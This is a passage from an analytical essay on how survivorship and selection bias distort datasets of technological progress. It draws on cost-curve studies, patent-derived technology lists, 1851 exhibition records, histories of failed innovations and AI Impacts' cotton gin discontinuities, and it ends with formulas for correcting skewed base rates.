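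The test also removed some technologies that may well have been improving. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper a year on average, but so erratically that the fall could have been due to chance. Primary aluminium became only about 2% cheaper a year, but it passed because its cost fell more steadily. Dropping erratic series should make costs look more predictable than they are. But refined cane sugar, which also failed the test, had been among the technologies with the best forecasts in Nagy and colleagues' study.

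A bigger worry is that Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies with hindsight, by looking at each complete data series, including the years they then tried to forecast. They tested their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to some past date and checking the result against later data. They wrote that this "fully mimics the process of making forecasts", but a forecaster in the early days of nuclear power could not have known that its costs would rise and left it out for that reason.

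The removal of electric ranges is a smaller matter, but it shows how a method can shut out declining technologies without anybody intending it. Wright's law needs the number of units ever made, and most records start after production did. Lafond and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that production had always grown at a constant rate:

earlier production = production in the first recorded year ÷ yearly growth rate

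If a factory made 100 units in the first recorded year and production grew by 10% a year, the formula implies that it had made 1,000 before that. With growth of 1%, the figure is 10,000. With no growth the formula has no answer, so the study excluded electric ranges. If production had shrunk, the formula would have given a negative number, so the study could not have included a technology in decline without changing this step, even with perfect records. For American milk, whose production grew by about 0.8% a year, the formula implies earlier production of roughly 125 times the first year's. Lafond and colleagues applied the correction to every product and accepted that it might not always be meaningful.

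### What pooling assumes

Many of these series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to test a forecasting method on one technology at a time. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled them, assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process. In this process, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Only the average change and the typical size of the shocks (the volatility) differ between technologies. Dividing each forecast error by its technology's volatility makes errors for beer and transistors comparable.

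If the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then, apart from a correction for small m:

expected squared error = volatility² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term accounts for accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term accounts for a slight error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 30 with five past changes and about 16 with sixteen, so the longer record nearly halves the squared error.

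The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. They used the same carry-over for every technology because the series were too short to estimate it separately for each one, though they expect it to vary.

Pooling also gives some technologies far more influence than others, because long series allow many more forecasts than short ones. The tests used 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Based on the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of these forecasts, and the five longest series supply about half. Sorbitol, a sweetener, supplies three. Giving every technology equal weight didn't qualitatively change the results, but only nine of the 53 series are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead.

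Nagy and colleagues made a similar assumption, which they said allowed them to view any technology as "drawn from an ensemble". It lets a forecaster who has only a short record for one technology use the records of others. Those records all come from products that stayed on the market, however, so the forecaster can't use them to estimate how often products leave it.

### Do many series cancel out the biases?

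Nagy and colleagues accepted that their series almost certainly contain significant errors, but argued that with so many independent series, any remaining overall bias should be "random rather than systematic".

This is right when the errors in different series are unrelated. If each of 62 cost figures is typically off by 10%, their average is then typically off by about 1.3%. But if all 62 are 10% too low, so is the average. Even a weak correlation between errors matters a lot. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, averaging 62 series reduces error only as much as averaging 62 ÷ (1 + 61 × 0.2), or fewer than five, independent ones.

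The series in the database don't look very independent. Of the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's tests, 39 are chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so the series from that book can't show what happened to the cost of plastics when oil prices rose sharply in 1973. Farmer and Lafond say they kept only one series where two covered the same technology, but their list still has two for low-density polyethylene and two for aluminium, perhaps because the records differ in some way.

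They did check whether their results depended on which technologies they included. They removed a random half of the 53, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with the time horizon in much the same way. This shows that no small group of technologies produced the pattern, but not that the 53 resemble technologies outside the database, because every random half comes from the same list. Similarly, the *Literary Digest* would still have predicted a win for Landon if it had discarded a random half of its 2.4 million ballots.

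Averaging over a sample can't remove a bias caused by a condition that every series had to satisfy. No product in Nagy and colleagues' sample disappeared in its third year, so no average over the sample can reflect such products. Lafond and colleagues were more cautious. They noted that the database comes from experience curves (plots of cost against cumulative production) in the published literature, not from a representative sample, and that this limits how far their results apply elsewhere. They knew of no database with suitable unit costs for all products. The literature probably adds a bias of its own, since a steadily falling curve makes a better paper than an erratic one.

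### Forecasting a technology that has already survived

These studies still give a decent idea of how wrong a simple extrapolation is likely to be for a product that has been on sale for a decade or more and has been getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of solar prices to estimate a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The missing early failures hardly matter here, because by 2013 solar power was no longer at risk of failing early.

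Reversals missing from the data could matter more. Farmer and Lafond mention that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then started rising around 1980, but coal plants aren't among their 66 technologies. Their data does contain several clear breaks in trend, which they found neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted, although few series were long enough to test this.

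Someone assessing a technology in its second year also needs to know whether it will stay in production. Suppose it has a 25% chance of staying in production for ten years and, if it does, an 80% chance of halving in cost over that time. The chance of both is 20%. A performance curve database can help estimate the 80% but not the 25%. The finding that 53 of 66 technologies (80%) became significantly cheaper has the same limitation, because it covers well-documented products, most of which had already found a market.

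More recent work has extended the method without removing this limit. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute volume, brings together a decade of research on performance curves at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) studies adoption rather than cost, using a new database of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their growth follows very similar S-curves, starting slowly, then accelerating, then levelling off. Forecasts made when a technology has reached 5% of its final level are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

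The 120 technologies in the database are all "mature". This excludes any technology that won 5% of its expected market and then vanished, because it has no mature S-curve. A forecaster looking at a new product's early sales can't be sure whether they are 5% of a large market or nearly all of a small one, and a survey of mature technologies can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

### Notable AI models

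INET Oxford is planning a new public collection of data on technological change, including how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. Researchers who study AI trends can already use shared collections such as Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models. That dataset includes only notable models, and how this rule affects a trend depends on what makes a model notable.

One natural inclusion test is whether a model set a record on a benchmark. Suppose the largest model each year uses four times as much computing power as the previous year's, while the typical model uses the same amount because the typical research group's budget hasn't grown. A list of record-setters will show computing power quadrupling every year. That trend is correct for models at the frontier, which may be what a forecaster wants, but it doesn't describe the growth of AI models in general.

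A list can also admit models for their citations or number of users, but both take time to accumulate. If older models can qualify through citations but last month's models can qualify only by setting records, the recent entries will be more concentrated at the frontier. Growth will then look faster than it was, even among notable models. The Swedish list of innovations that had to reach a certain turnover by 1980 had a related fault, but it made recent progress look slower.

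Selection by performance can also distort conclusions about what causes progress. Suppose a model needs ten points to set a record, and gets points for both computing power and the quality of its methods. A model with eight points for computing power needs only two for methods, while one with four needs six. Among models that only just set a record, those with less computing power will therefore have better methods, even if the two are unrelated among models as a whole. A researcher who compares large and small models on the list without allowing for this will underestimate how much computing power helps, because the small models listed had unusually good methods.

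A list of notable models is even less suitable for estimating how often AI projects fail. Most unsuccessful models attract no attention, and an abandoned training run produces no finished model to list.

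## Can patents and text supply the whole population?

A patent office grants a patent before anyone knows whether the invention will sell, so its records include failures. Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, gives the example of two consecutive US patents. Number 8,294 went to Isaac Singer for an improved sewing machine, and by 1880 a third of American households owned a machine based on his model. Number 8,295 went to Francis Wilbar for an improved roof that people rarely used. A list of notable inventions would include only the first. Patent files are also enormous and searchable, and two groups of researchers have used them to build very large lists of technologies.

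### Sorting every patent

A single patent classification is too crude to define a technology domain. Moser mentions a patent class, "dispensing solids", that contains both toothpaste tubes and manure spreaders. Singh and colleagues addressed this problem by building their domains from overlaps between the US and international classifications. If the second system has a class for farm machinery, for instance, the manure spreaders fall into a different overlap from the toothpaste tubes.

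Some overlaps arise by chance. In a file of a million patents, a class of 10,000 and an unrelated class of 20,000 would share about 200 patents if examiners assigned patents to classes at random. Singh and colleagues therefore compared their overlaps with random ones, and they assigned each patent to the largest overlap it belonged to. The two classification systems produced about 13,100 overlaps. Singh and colleagues kept only the 1,757 with at least 100 patents, which contain 97.14% of all the patents.

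The list covers 97% of patents but 13% of overlaps. Many of the small overlaps are probably accidents of classification, which is a good reason to drop them. But a technology that three firms tried for a few years and abandoned might also leave only a few dozen patents, and so might a very new one. Assigning patents to the largest overlap could make new technologies even more likely to be dropped, because an invention that belongs to both an old field and a new one will usually count towards the old one. The data also end in mid-2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

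### Estimating how fast each domain improves

Measuring how fast a technology improves normally takes long performance records, which most of the 1,757 domains don't have, so Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from patent citations. Patents cite earlier patents, and a patent is central in this network if, roughly, many chains of citations run through it. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) repeatedly fitted candidate predictors to part of the data and tested them on the rest. The most reliable predictor of a technology's yearly improvement was the centrality of the patents that its own patents cite, which accounted for 64% of the variance.

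The preprint's estimates of how fast performance improves range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. Performance doubles in about 37 years at the lowest rate and in about seven months at the highest. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a range of 2% to 216% for the later published version, with a different domain improving fastest. It also reports that more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, one of the few claims about "most technologies" based on something close to a complete list.

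Estimates of this kind vary less than the real rates. If a predictor accounts for 64% of the variance, its predictions have 80% of the real spread (the square root of 0.64), so there should be more very slow and very fast technologies than the list suggests. If the rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimated 80% below the threshold corresponds to a real share of about 75%, so the claim about most technologies still holds. Leaving out the small overlaps may not matter much here either, since the number of patents in a field was not a strong indicator of a higher rate. Omitting them would matter much more for an estimate of how many technologies fail.

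A bigger worry is whether the 64% holds outside the 30 technologies used to calibrate the method. Their patents make up less than 15% of the US total. Thirty domains of average size would hold under 2%, so these 30 are probably much larger than most. An earlier version of the method used 28 technologies, including solar panels, fuel cells, 3-D printing and genome sequencing, according to an article reposted by the IEEE Signal Processing Society. Most of these have an obvious number to track, such as the cost of a watt or of a genome.

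That earlier version predicted improvement from how recent a technology's patents were and how often later patents cited them. MIT News reported that its results also closely matched the measured rates. Two formulas can both fit about thirty technologies well and still give different predictions for the other seventeen hundred.

Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software and clinical medicine. Yet according to Magee, the domains with estimated rates above that of integrated chips are mostly based on software and algorithms. There is therefore little measured data to check most of the highest estimates against.

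The estimates give a believable ranking. Software does seem to improve quickly, and it is plausible that the slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles. But a believable ranking doesn't show that the fastest domain improves by 216% a year rather than 60%. That domain is called "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels", and its estimate doesn't come with a metric that anyone could measure, so it's unclear what would be improving. The same patent centrality might also go with slower progress in medicine than in electronics, because a new drug has to go through years of trials however central the patents behind it. Until someone measures a few domains in both fields, it seems safer to treat these estimates as a rough ranking than as rates. An independent check is more valuable because the researchers have founded a company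 to develop the method and applied for a patent on it.

The list gives each domain a single yearly rate, so even perfect estimates wouldn't show how often technologies jump.

### Finding technologies in text

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, looked for new phrases instead of combinations of classes. They started with about three million patents that American inventors had applied for between 1976 and 2014, and narrowed down the two-word phrases in them:

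| Requirement | What remained |
|---|---|
| Appears at least twice in a patent | 17 million phrases |
| Absent from a collection of American English up to 1970 | 1.5 million phrases |
| Appears in patents with enough citations | 36,563 phrases |
| Leads to a Wikipedia page about a technology | 4,277 phrases for 2,746 technologies |
| Patenting accelerated after 1976 | 1,899 phrases for 1,286 technologies |
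| More than 100 company earnings calls mention it | 276 technologies |

The early steps mostly remove things that aren't new technologies. Comparing the patents with older English removes phrases such as "equipment used". The Wikipedia step is meant to separate technologies from problems, such as "greenhouse gases", and from management terms. A page passes if it has a section title containing a word like "applications" or "types" and none containing a word like "symptoms" or "strategy". When research assistants classified 700 entries by hand, the filter matched their confident judgments 73% of the time.

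But a technology must also have done well to be included. Patents containing the phrase must together have received about as many citations as 1,000 average patents from the same classes and years. The technology must have a Wikipedia page, and patenting must have grown by at least 10% a year for five years. Kalyani and colleagues note that the phrases that fail this growth test mostly describe older technologies, such as diesel fuel. A new technology that attracted some patents and then stalled would also fail, so the test removes some cases a study of failure would need.

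Kalyani and colleagues searched 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019, in which executives of listed companies discussed quarterly results with investors. The search picked out 276 technologies from the list of 1,286, including cloud computing and machine learning, that the paper calls "economically impactful". The others stay on the list, but these 276 account for about 77% of the job postings that mention any listed technology. The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is not among the 276, although hospitals everywhere use it.

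Someone who studies only the 276 has therefore selected technologies that businesses were using or at least wanted to talk about. Businesses can talk about a technology before they use it much, as with the self-driving car, which is among the most-mentioned technologies that emerged in the 2000s. A technology that businesses tried and dropped before 2002 would probably have too few mentions to qualify.

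All 1,286 technologies had already passed the tests for citations and growth, so 276 out of 1,286 does not mean that about one in five new technologies becomes important. The share among everything that inventors tried must be far lower. The total also depends heavily on the inclusion rules. An earlier version of the study, *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), used the same three kinds of text but followed only 29 technologies. Kalyani and colleagues "make no claim of completeness", and a list of successes suits their study of how jobs involving new technologies spread.

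Text searches can also miss successful technologies. Kalyani and colleagues note that a technology can become so common that employers stop mentioning it in job postings, a case of what the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few employers, for example, advertise for someone who can work with electricity. This problem is one reason the study covers only fairly recent technologies.

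### Inventions without patents

Both lists start from patents, so they can include an unpatented invention only through a related patent. The recipe for Coca-Cola is an example of an unpatented invention. If its inventor had patented it, it would have entered the public domain in 1903.

To find out how common such cases were, Moser used the catalogues of the Crystal Palace exhibition, the first world's fair, held in London in 1851. Local commissions had chosen the exhibits for "novelty and usefulness", whether or not they had patents. Moser found patents for 708 of the 6,377 British exhibits and 84 of the 550 American ones.

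| Industry | British exhibits | Share with patents | American exhibits | Share with patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing machinery | 242 | 30% | 32 | 44% |
| Engines | 406 | 25% | 31 | 42% |
| Agricultural machinery | 261 | 20% | 27 | 37% |
| Textiles | 1,679 | 7% | 117 | 6% |
| Chemicals | 136 | 5% | 32 | 0% |
| Mining and metallurgy | 418 | 5% | 52 | 8% |
| All ten industries | 6,377 | 11% | 550 | 15% |

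Whether an invention was patented depended much more on its industry than on its country, even though a British patent could cost $37,000 and an American one $618, in 2000 dollars. Moser thinks this is because inventors avoided patents when they could keep their inventions secret. That was easier in some industries than in others. Singer took only 11 days to work out how a rival's sewing machine worked, but European dyers failed for centuries to copy the bright red that Asian dyers got from the madder plant.

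British patents alone would give a distorted picture of the exhibition. Engines and the two kinds of machinery made up 14% of all exhibits but 32% of patented ones, while textiles made up 26% of all exhibits but 16% of patented ones. Prize winners made up 28% of all exhibits and 39% of patented ones. Patents include plenty of failures, but they still over-represent better inventions, at least as the exhibition's juries judged them.

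Patent counts can also show a rise in invention that didn't happen. The share of American chemical exhibits with a patent rose from zero in 1851 to 2% in 1876, 16% in 1893 and 18% in 1915. Even if chemists had exhibited the same number of inventions each time, the number with patents would have risen about sevenfold between 1876 and 1893. Moser attributes the rise to the periodic table of 1869, which made chemical secrets easier to uncover. Other causes are hard to rule out, because her data include only about ten patented exhibits in 1893 and cover only chemicals at the later fairs.

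The exhibition isn't a complete list of inventions either. Inventors who relied on secrecy had a reason to stay away, which would make the 11% too high. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012), the published article, uses more than 8,000 exhibits from several fairs and again finds that 89% of the British exhibits of 1851 had no patent. Her earlier study, *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005), finds that inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on industries where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. Patent laws therefore seem to affect what people invent as well as what gets into the records.

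### What does 97% coverage establish?

If inventors patent 11% of their inventions, a list that covers 97% of patents covers just under 11% of inventions. Suppose 30% of the inventions on a list have some outcome. If the list covers 97% of all inventions, the rate among all inventions must be between 29% and 32%, whatever happened to the missing ones. If the list covers only 11%, the rate could be from 3% to 92%.

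The share of inventions that are patented has probably changed since 1851, and it has certainly shifted between industries. By 1994, chemicals and pharmaceuticals were the only industries, of 33 surveyed, where firms considered patents the most effective protection. Moser gives software as an example of an industry that depends less on patents. If she is right, the patent record may be least complete in software, where Singh and colleagues' estimated rates are highest and hardest to check.

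Near-complete coverage of patents still has advantages over nominations or an encyclopedia. Nobody chose the 1,757 domains because they were famous or seemed to have jumped, and a statement about patented technologies in general has almost no sampling error. Foreign residents also file about half of US patent applications, so the record isn't purely American.

To estimate how often inventions fail, it would make more sense to draw individual patents at random and trace what became of each. A draw from the patents of 1851 would be as likely to include Wilbar's roof as Singer's sewing machine. In Singh and colleagues' list, a modern patent like Wilbar's is hidden in the average for its domain, and its wording would probably never collect enough citations to enter Kalyani and colleagues' list.

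## Why do successes leave better records than failures?

Francis Wilbar's roof left a patent, but many failures don't leave even that. A new product can drop out of the record at four points. Its makers may stop production before anyone has collected much data, and they may then destroy their papers or refuse to show them. Historians may write about something else. Encyclopedia editors, who depend on published sources, will then have nothing to cite. If half of all failures drop out at each point, one in sixteen reaches the encyclopedia. Successes drop out too, so the record is biased only to the extent that they drop out less often than failures.

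Failures are numerous. In *Von Wasserwerfern und Mikrowellen*, an essay on types of failed innovation, the historian Reinhold Bauer (2006) cites an estimate that even large companies in the 1960s spent about 85% of their development time on products that never succeeded in the market. The share of products that failed was probably higher, because companies tend to give up on failures early. If a successful product took twice as long to develop as a failed one, about 92% of products would have failed.

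Many of those products presumably never went on sale. Bauer himself studies a narrower group. He defines a failed innovation as one that worked, came into use and disappeared without earning back the money invested in it.

### From the factory to the encyclopedia

One of Bauer's cases is hydraulic coal mining, in which water cannons break up the coal and pumps carry the coal and water to the surface. The company Ruhrkohle converted a mine in Dortmund to this method, opened it in November 1977 and closed it in November 1980. The mine therefore produced about three years of data, too few for Nagy and colleagues' collection of cost data, which requires ten consecutive years.

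Another of his cases produced even less. In the 1930s, a German engineer designed a cargo raft made of standard tubes, which special cranes could lift out of the water and move to other vehicles, much as cranes now move shipping containers. Trials began in the 1940s before the cranes were ready, and nobody would pay to equip the ports. The raft never had a normal year of operation to measure.

Even when documents exist, outsiders may not get to see them. Bauer (2021) writes in *Verborgene Flops* that companies have little interest in opening their archives to people who study failures. Public funding may help, because a publicly funded project is probably more likely to leave reports that a historian can read. From May 1978, for example, the West German research ministry paid half of the Dortmund mine's losses.

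Those reports can still mislead. Ruhrkohle had relied on two large trials that seemed to show hydraulic mining was ready for use. In one, the coal-processing plant was too small to test the mining equipment properly, so the output in the final report was an estimate from short runs. The other took place in favourable geology, although its report described the conditions as difficult. A surveyor who found only these reports would record hydraulic mining as a productive new method.

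Historians have also had limited interest in failures. In 1959, Howard Mumford Jones called on historians of technology to study them more. Bauer's conference paper *Failed innovations* (2013) notes that others repeated the request over the next five decades, but that only a few scholars took it up, starting in the late 1980s. Coopersmith's *The Elephant in the Room* argues that historians have concentrated on what worked and so have an oversimplified picture of how technologies develop. Both men study failure, so they have some reason to consider it neglected.

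In *Technology's Storytellers*, John Staudenmaier analysed nearly 300 articles from the journal *Technology and Culture* to find out what historians of technology had in common. He said in an Invention & Technology interview, *The Frailties and Beauties of Technological Creativity*, that historians who concentrated on how machines were designed usually assumed that technology meant progress, and that those who studied technology's social setting did so too, to a significant degree. Historians who make this assumption have less reason to study failed machines.

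### When does a technology count as a failure?

The record also depends on who decides that something failed, and when. Graeme Gooday argues in *Re-writing the "book of blots"* that historians should not treat failure as a property of the technology. People judge technologies by the standards of their own society, and they may never settle their disagreements. Gooday would therefore look for the failure in how people used a technology, including their expectations and skills.

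Whether a technology counts as a failure can depend on the date of the survey. Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, put the first microwave oven on the market in 1947. It was the size of a refrigerator and cost $2,000. Only a few large kitchens bought it, so Raytheon stopped making it after some years. A 1955 survey of kitchen technology would have listed the microwave oven as a failure. Japanese companies worked on smaller, cheaper models from the 1960s, and the ovens became a great success in the 1980s. Bauer concludes that a technology can be called a failure only for a particular period and region.

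The oven's early failure is fairly well known, probably because its later success gave people a reason to write its history. An appliance that failed in 1947 and never succeeded later would be much harder to find. Gooday describes one school of historians that treats failure as an ordinary step on the way to success, and cases chosen with that in mind will nearly always end in success. Anyone who samples failures from such histories will therefore overestimate how often failed technologies later succeed.

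The choice of test matters as much as the date. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan wrote about gas refrigerators, which lost out to electric ones. Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012) quotes a summary of her article as saying that the world is full of "failed machines" that worked perfectly well but that people no longer use. By that standard, black-and-white television is a failure, but under Bauer's definition it is a success if its makers earned back their costs. He would also call a product a success if it did so only briefly, in a small niche.

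Bauer accepts that his commercial test doesn't make failure objective, and says it is hard to apply where the state has largely replaced the market, which makes the Dortmund mine an awkward case. In 1980, some people inside and outside Ruhrkohle still supported hydraulic mining and blamed the unsuitable site and the early closure. A survey that included only failures everyone agreed on would therefore leave the mine out.

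### The thousand-year cotton gins

Poor records affect claims about sudden jumps as well as claims about failure. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* describes two earlier machines. The foot gin, which appears in the data in 1747, left the worker's hands free to feed in the cotton. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power. Both gins show apparent jumps of over a thousand years of progress in cotton cleaned per person per day, but these jumps may only reflect gaps in the record.

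The evidence is mostly second-hand or third-hand claims. The researchers sorted these into credible and not credible, but acknowledge that they may have misclassified some. They also dated each gin by when somebody made a claim about it, because invention dates were hard to find, so a machine that had been in use for twenty years could appear in the data as new.

In the data, output grew by about 0.05% a year before the foot gin and about 4% a year afterwards. At 0.05% a year, output takes nearly 1,400 years to double, so even a modest improvement looks centuries early. Suppose that gins then improved steadily and doubled their output over the next fifty years. The first discontinuity in the record would depend on how many of the new gins somebody had measured:

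| Measurements during the fifty years | Size of the first discontinuity |
|---|---|
| One, at the end | About 1,340 years |
| One every ten years | About 270 years |
| One every year | About 27 years |

The gins improve equally fast in all three cases. Even with yearly measurements, a discontinuity of 27 years remains because the rate of progress did change. The other thirteen centuries of the discontinuity come from missing data.

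Missing data can also make a jump look too small. The earliest evidence of a gin with a single roller is a Buddhist painting from the fifth century. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied many of the figures, suggests that archaeologists may have overlooked much older gins. If people had been cleaning cotton at the same speed for thousands of years, progress before 1747 was even slower than it seems, and the foot gin was further ahead of the trend.

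Whitney's gin has gaps in its record too, although it is by far the most famous of the three. Mechanics copied and improved it almost immediately, and all the plausible figures seem to come from these later versions. AI Impacts therefore had to guess how much of the improvement was Whitney's. His original gin was at most 25 years ahead of the trend, and about 13 years ahead if it accounted for half of the progress since Eve's. Whitney's own surviving figure would make the jump much bigger, but it implies 1,250 pounds per person per day, while estimates for slightly later gins are below 400.

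Even a famous technology may therefore have poor data. A conference poster, *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, says that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, because most have been content to note that it set off the cotton boom. It may not even have done that, since AI Impacts found that American cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and continued to grow at much the same pace afterward. Lakwete argues that the history of the gin was continuous, though she may not mean quite the same thing by "continuous" as AI Impacts does.

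The foot gin, by contrast, was widely used but never became famous. It was still in use in the mid-1860s, more than a century after it appears in the data and some seventy years after Whitney's invention. Eve's gin produced more per worker, but it was expensive and needed a reinforced building to withstand the vibration. A history that lists only new inventions would move from the foot gin to Eve's and then to Whitney's, as if each had replaced the last, and miss what many planters were using.

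### Why are there so few jumps before 1800?

Nine of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large, robust discontinuities happened in 1858 or later. The exception is the Pyramid of Djoser, which dates from about 2650 BC. This could easily give the impression that technology hardly ever advanced in jumps before the industrial age.

But AI Impacts did measure big jumps in earlier centuries. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic, and a balloon flight in 1784 was a discontinuity of 1,032 years in altitude. Neither counted as robust, and few records from before 1800 are good enough to show the well-formed trend that the rule requires. The balloon flight was probably still a real jump, since it's hard to believe that people had gradually reached such heights without anybody writing it down.

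Most of the discontinuities that AI Impacts found date from after 1800, even when the ones it judged not robust are included, so the robustness rule doesn't fully explain the pattern. Part of the reason is the choice of case studies. At least eight of the 21, including those on chess programs, superconductors and particle accelerators, use records that begin after 1800, so they could not have shown an earlier jump. Early records also tend to have few data points, which leaves fewer places for a jump to appear.

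Technology may really have become more prone to jumps as well, since progress has sped up over the last two centuries. If better records were the main cause, one might expect to find more and more jumps as record-keeping improved. But of the nine events since 1900 that produced a robust discontinuity of any size, seven had happened by 1960. This is only weak evidence against better records as the main cause, because if events were spread evenly from 1900 to 2020, at least seven of the nine would happen by 1960 about one time in eleven.

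### Failures that everyone remembers

Some failures leave far better records than most successes. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, but people still write about it, and its size is easy to look up. The Dortmund mine was also well known in its day. Newspapers all over West Germany covered its opening, and in 1979 a gas explosion there killed eight miners.

Engineers have studied accidents particularly closely. Los Angeles Review of Books' *No Success Like Failure*, a review of a book by the engineer Henry Petroski, asks why people have not learned to prevent accidents whose causes they understand so well. Understanding those causes requires detailed records. But an accident is a different kind of failure from a product that nobody buys. A bridge can collapse while its type remains in use worldwide, so detailed records of the collapse are little help in estimating how often new types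 of bridge become widely used.

Bauer's examples suggest that people mainly remember spectacular or recent failures. In 2021, he named the Transrapid, a German magnetic levitation train, and an emergency-call app whose launch had just gone wrong. He thought people had largely forgotten the electric plough and an early railway that ran on air pressure, though both were real attempts to introduce a new technology.

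How well a case is recorded depends on its size as well as its outcome. A large public project that fails may well leave more documents than one that succeeds, because journalists and officials want to know where the money went, but an ordinary product that fails may leave almost nothing. A survey of projects that made the news could therefore overstate how often technologies fail, while a survey of products with long sales records would understate it. Both could easily miss a profitable device that served a small niche for a few years.

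A surveyor can misclassify even a case that received heavy press coverage. Newspapers hailed the Dortmund mine as the most modern in Europe, and even as the rescue of coal mining in the Ruhr, while its problems were already mounting. Someone who read only the coverage of the opening would take the mine for a success.

Famous failures may also give a misleading idea of why technologies fail. The Itera, a plastic bicycle that began as a hobby project by Volvo engineers, went on sale in 1982. It was sturdy, comfortable and made of few parts. But its frame had to be unusually thick to be stiff enough, and buyers found it clumsy and old-fashioned. Riding one also took some social courage, as Bauer puts it, because people might laugh. A list of memorable disasters would probably leave the Itera out, because its failure caused no explosion or huge loss of public money.

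## How far does a skewed sample move a base rate, and can it be corrected?

Suppose companies launch 1,000 new products and 100 of them succeed. A historian later compiles a list that includes 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. The list has 80 successes and 90 failures, so its success rate is 47%, although the true rate is 10%.

To do this calculation for any list, let p be the true share of successes, s the chance that a success gets onto the list, and f the chance that a failure does:

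observed share = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

The calculation is simpler in odds, which compare the number of successes with the number of failures. The true odds in the example are 1 to 9. A success is eight times as likely as a failure to get onto the list, so the odds on the list are 8 to 9:

observed odds = true odds × (s ÷ f)

Only the ratio of s to f matters. A historian who found 8% of the successes and 1% of the failures would also get 47%, so a longer list is no less skewed unless the extra work raises f by a larger proportion than s.

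If successes are eight times as likely as failures to enter the sample, a true success rate of 1% looks like 7%, and 50% looks like 89%. A bias this large can easily build up from smaller ones. Suppose that 90% of successes and 50% of failures get past each of the four points at which a product can drop out of the record. The final sample then contains 66% of the successes but only 6% of the failures, and a true success rate of 10% looks like 54%.

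### Working back to the true rate

The formula also works in reverse:

true odds = observed odds × (f ÷ s)

The difficulty is that surveyors rarely know f. If the historian's list shows 80 successes and 90 failures, and s is 80%, the true rate depends on f like this:

| Guess for f | Failures in the population | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 113 | 47% |
| 40% | 225 | 31% |
| 20% | 450 | 18% |
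| 10% | 900 | 10% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1% |

The list is the same in every row, so the historian can't choose between the rows by studying it more closely. When successes are rare, halving the guess for f roughly halves the estimated base rate. If the inclusion rule excludes all failures, f is zero and the observed rate is 100% whatever the true rate was, so the observed rate can't be corrected.

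### Did the first firm to sell a product usually survive?

Business researchers used to think that the first firm to sell a new kind of product usually kept a large share of the market. Much of their evidence came from two databases, PIMS and ASSESSOR, which covered only surviving businesses and brands. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead looked for the first sellers in 450 articles and 125 books, and tried to find accounts written close to the events.

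They counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling the product under its original brand name. By this test, 17 of 36 pioneers (47%) had failed, which matches the figure from the historian's list only by coincidence.

| | Historical records | Databases of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | 47% | None, by design |
| Average market share of pioneers | 10% | About 30% |
| Pioneers that lead their market | 11% | Almost half |

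Leaving out the failed pioneers raises the average market share in Golder and Tellis's data from 10% to 19%, so the missing failures explain about half of the gap between 10% and 30%.

Golder and Tellis thought the rest probably came from misidentified pioneers. PIMS relied on one informant in each business, and 52% of the businesses classified themselves as pioneers. People at a successful firm may believe that it came first, especially if the true pioneer has disappeared. One earlier study, for example, listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years before it. Golder and Tellis also looked at the firms that led each market in its early growth. Only 8% of these firms had failed. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer and had a market share of 28%, close to what the databases gave for "pioneers".

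The formula doesn't cover this kind of error, because it applies only when omitting a failure makes the list shorter. Suppose that the pioneers failed in 47 of 100 markets, and that a later winner is wrongly listed as the pioneer in 30 of those 47. The list will show 83% of pioneers surviving instead of 53%, and looking for missing entries won't reveal the error, because the list will still have 100.

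Golder and Tellis chose three samples in different ways, partly to see how much the choice of cases mattered. The failure rate was 53% among 17 fairly recent consumer products and 50% among 12 products from a magazine's list of long-lasting market leaders. Among seven products with famous pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid, it was 29%. A lower rate would be expected if survival makes a pioneer famous, but with only seven cases, a gap this large between the first sample and the famous one would arise by chance about one time in four.

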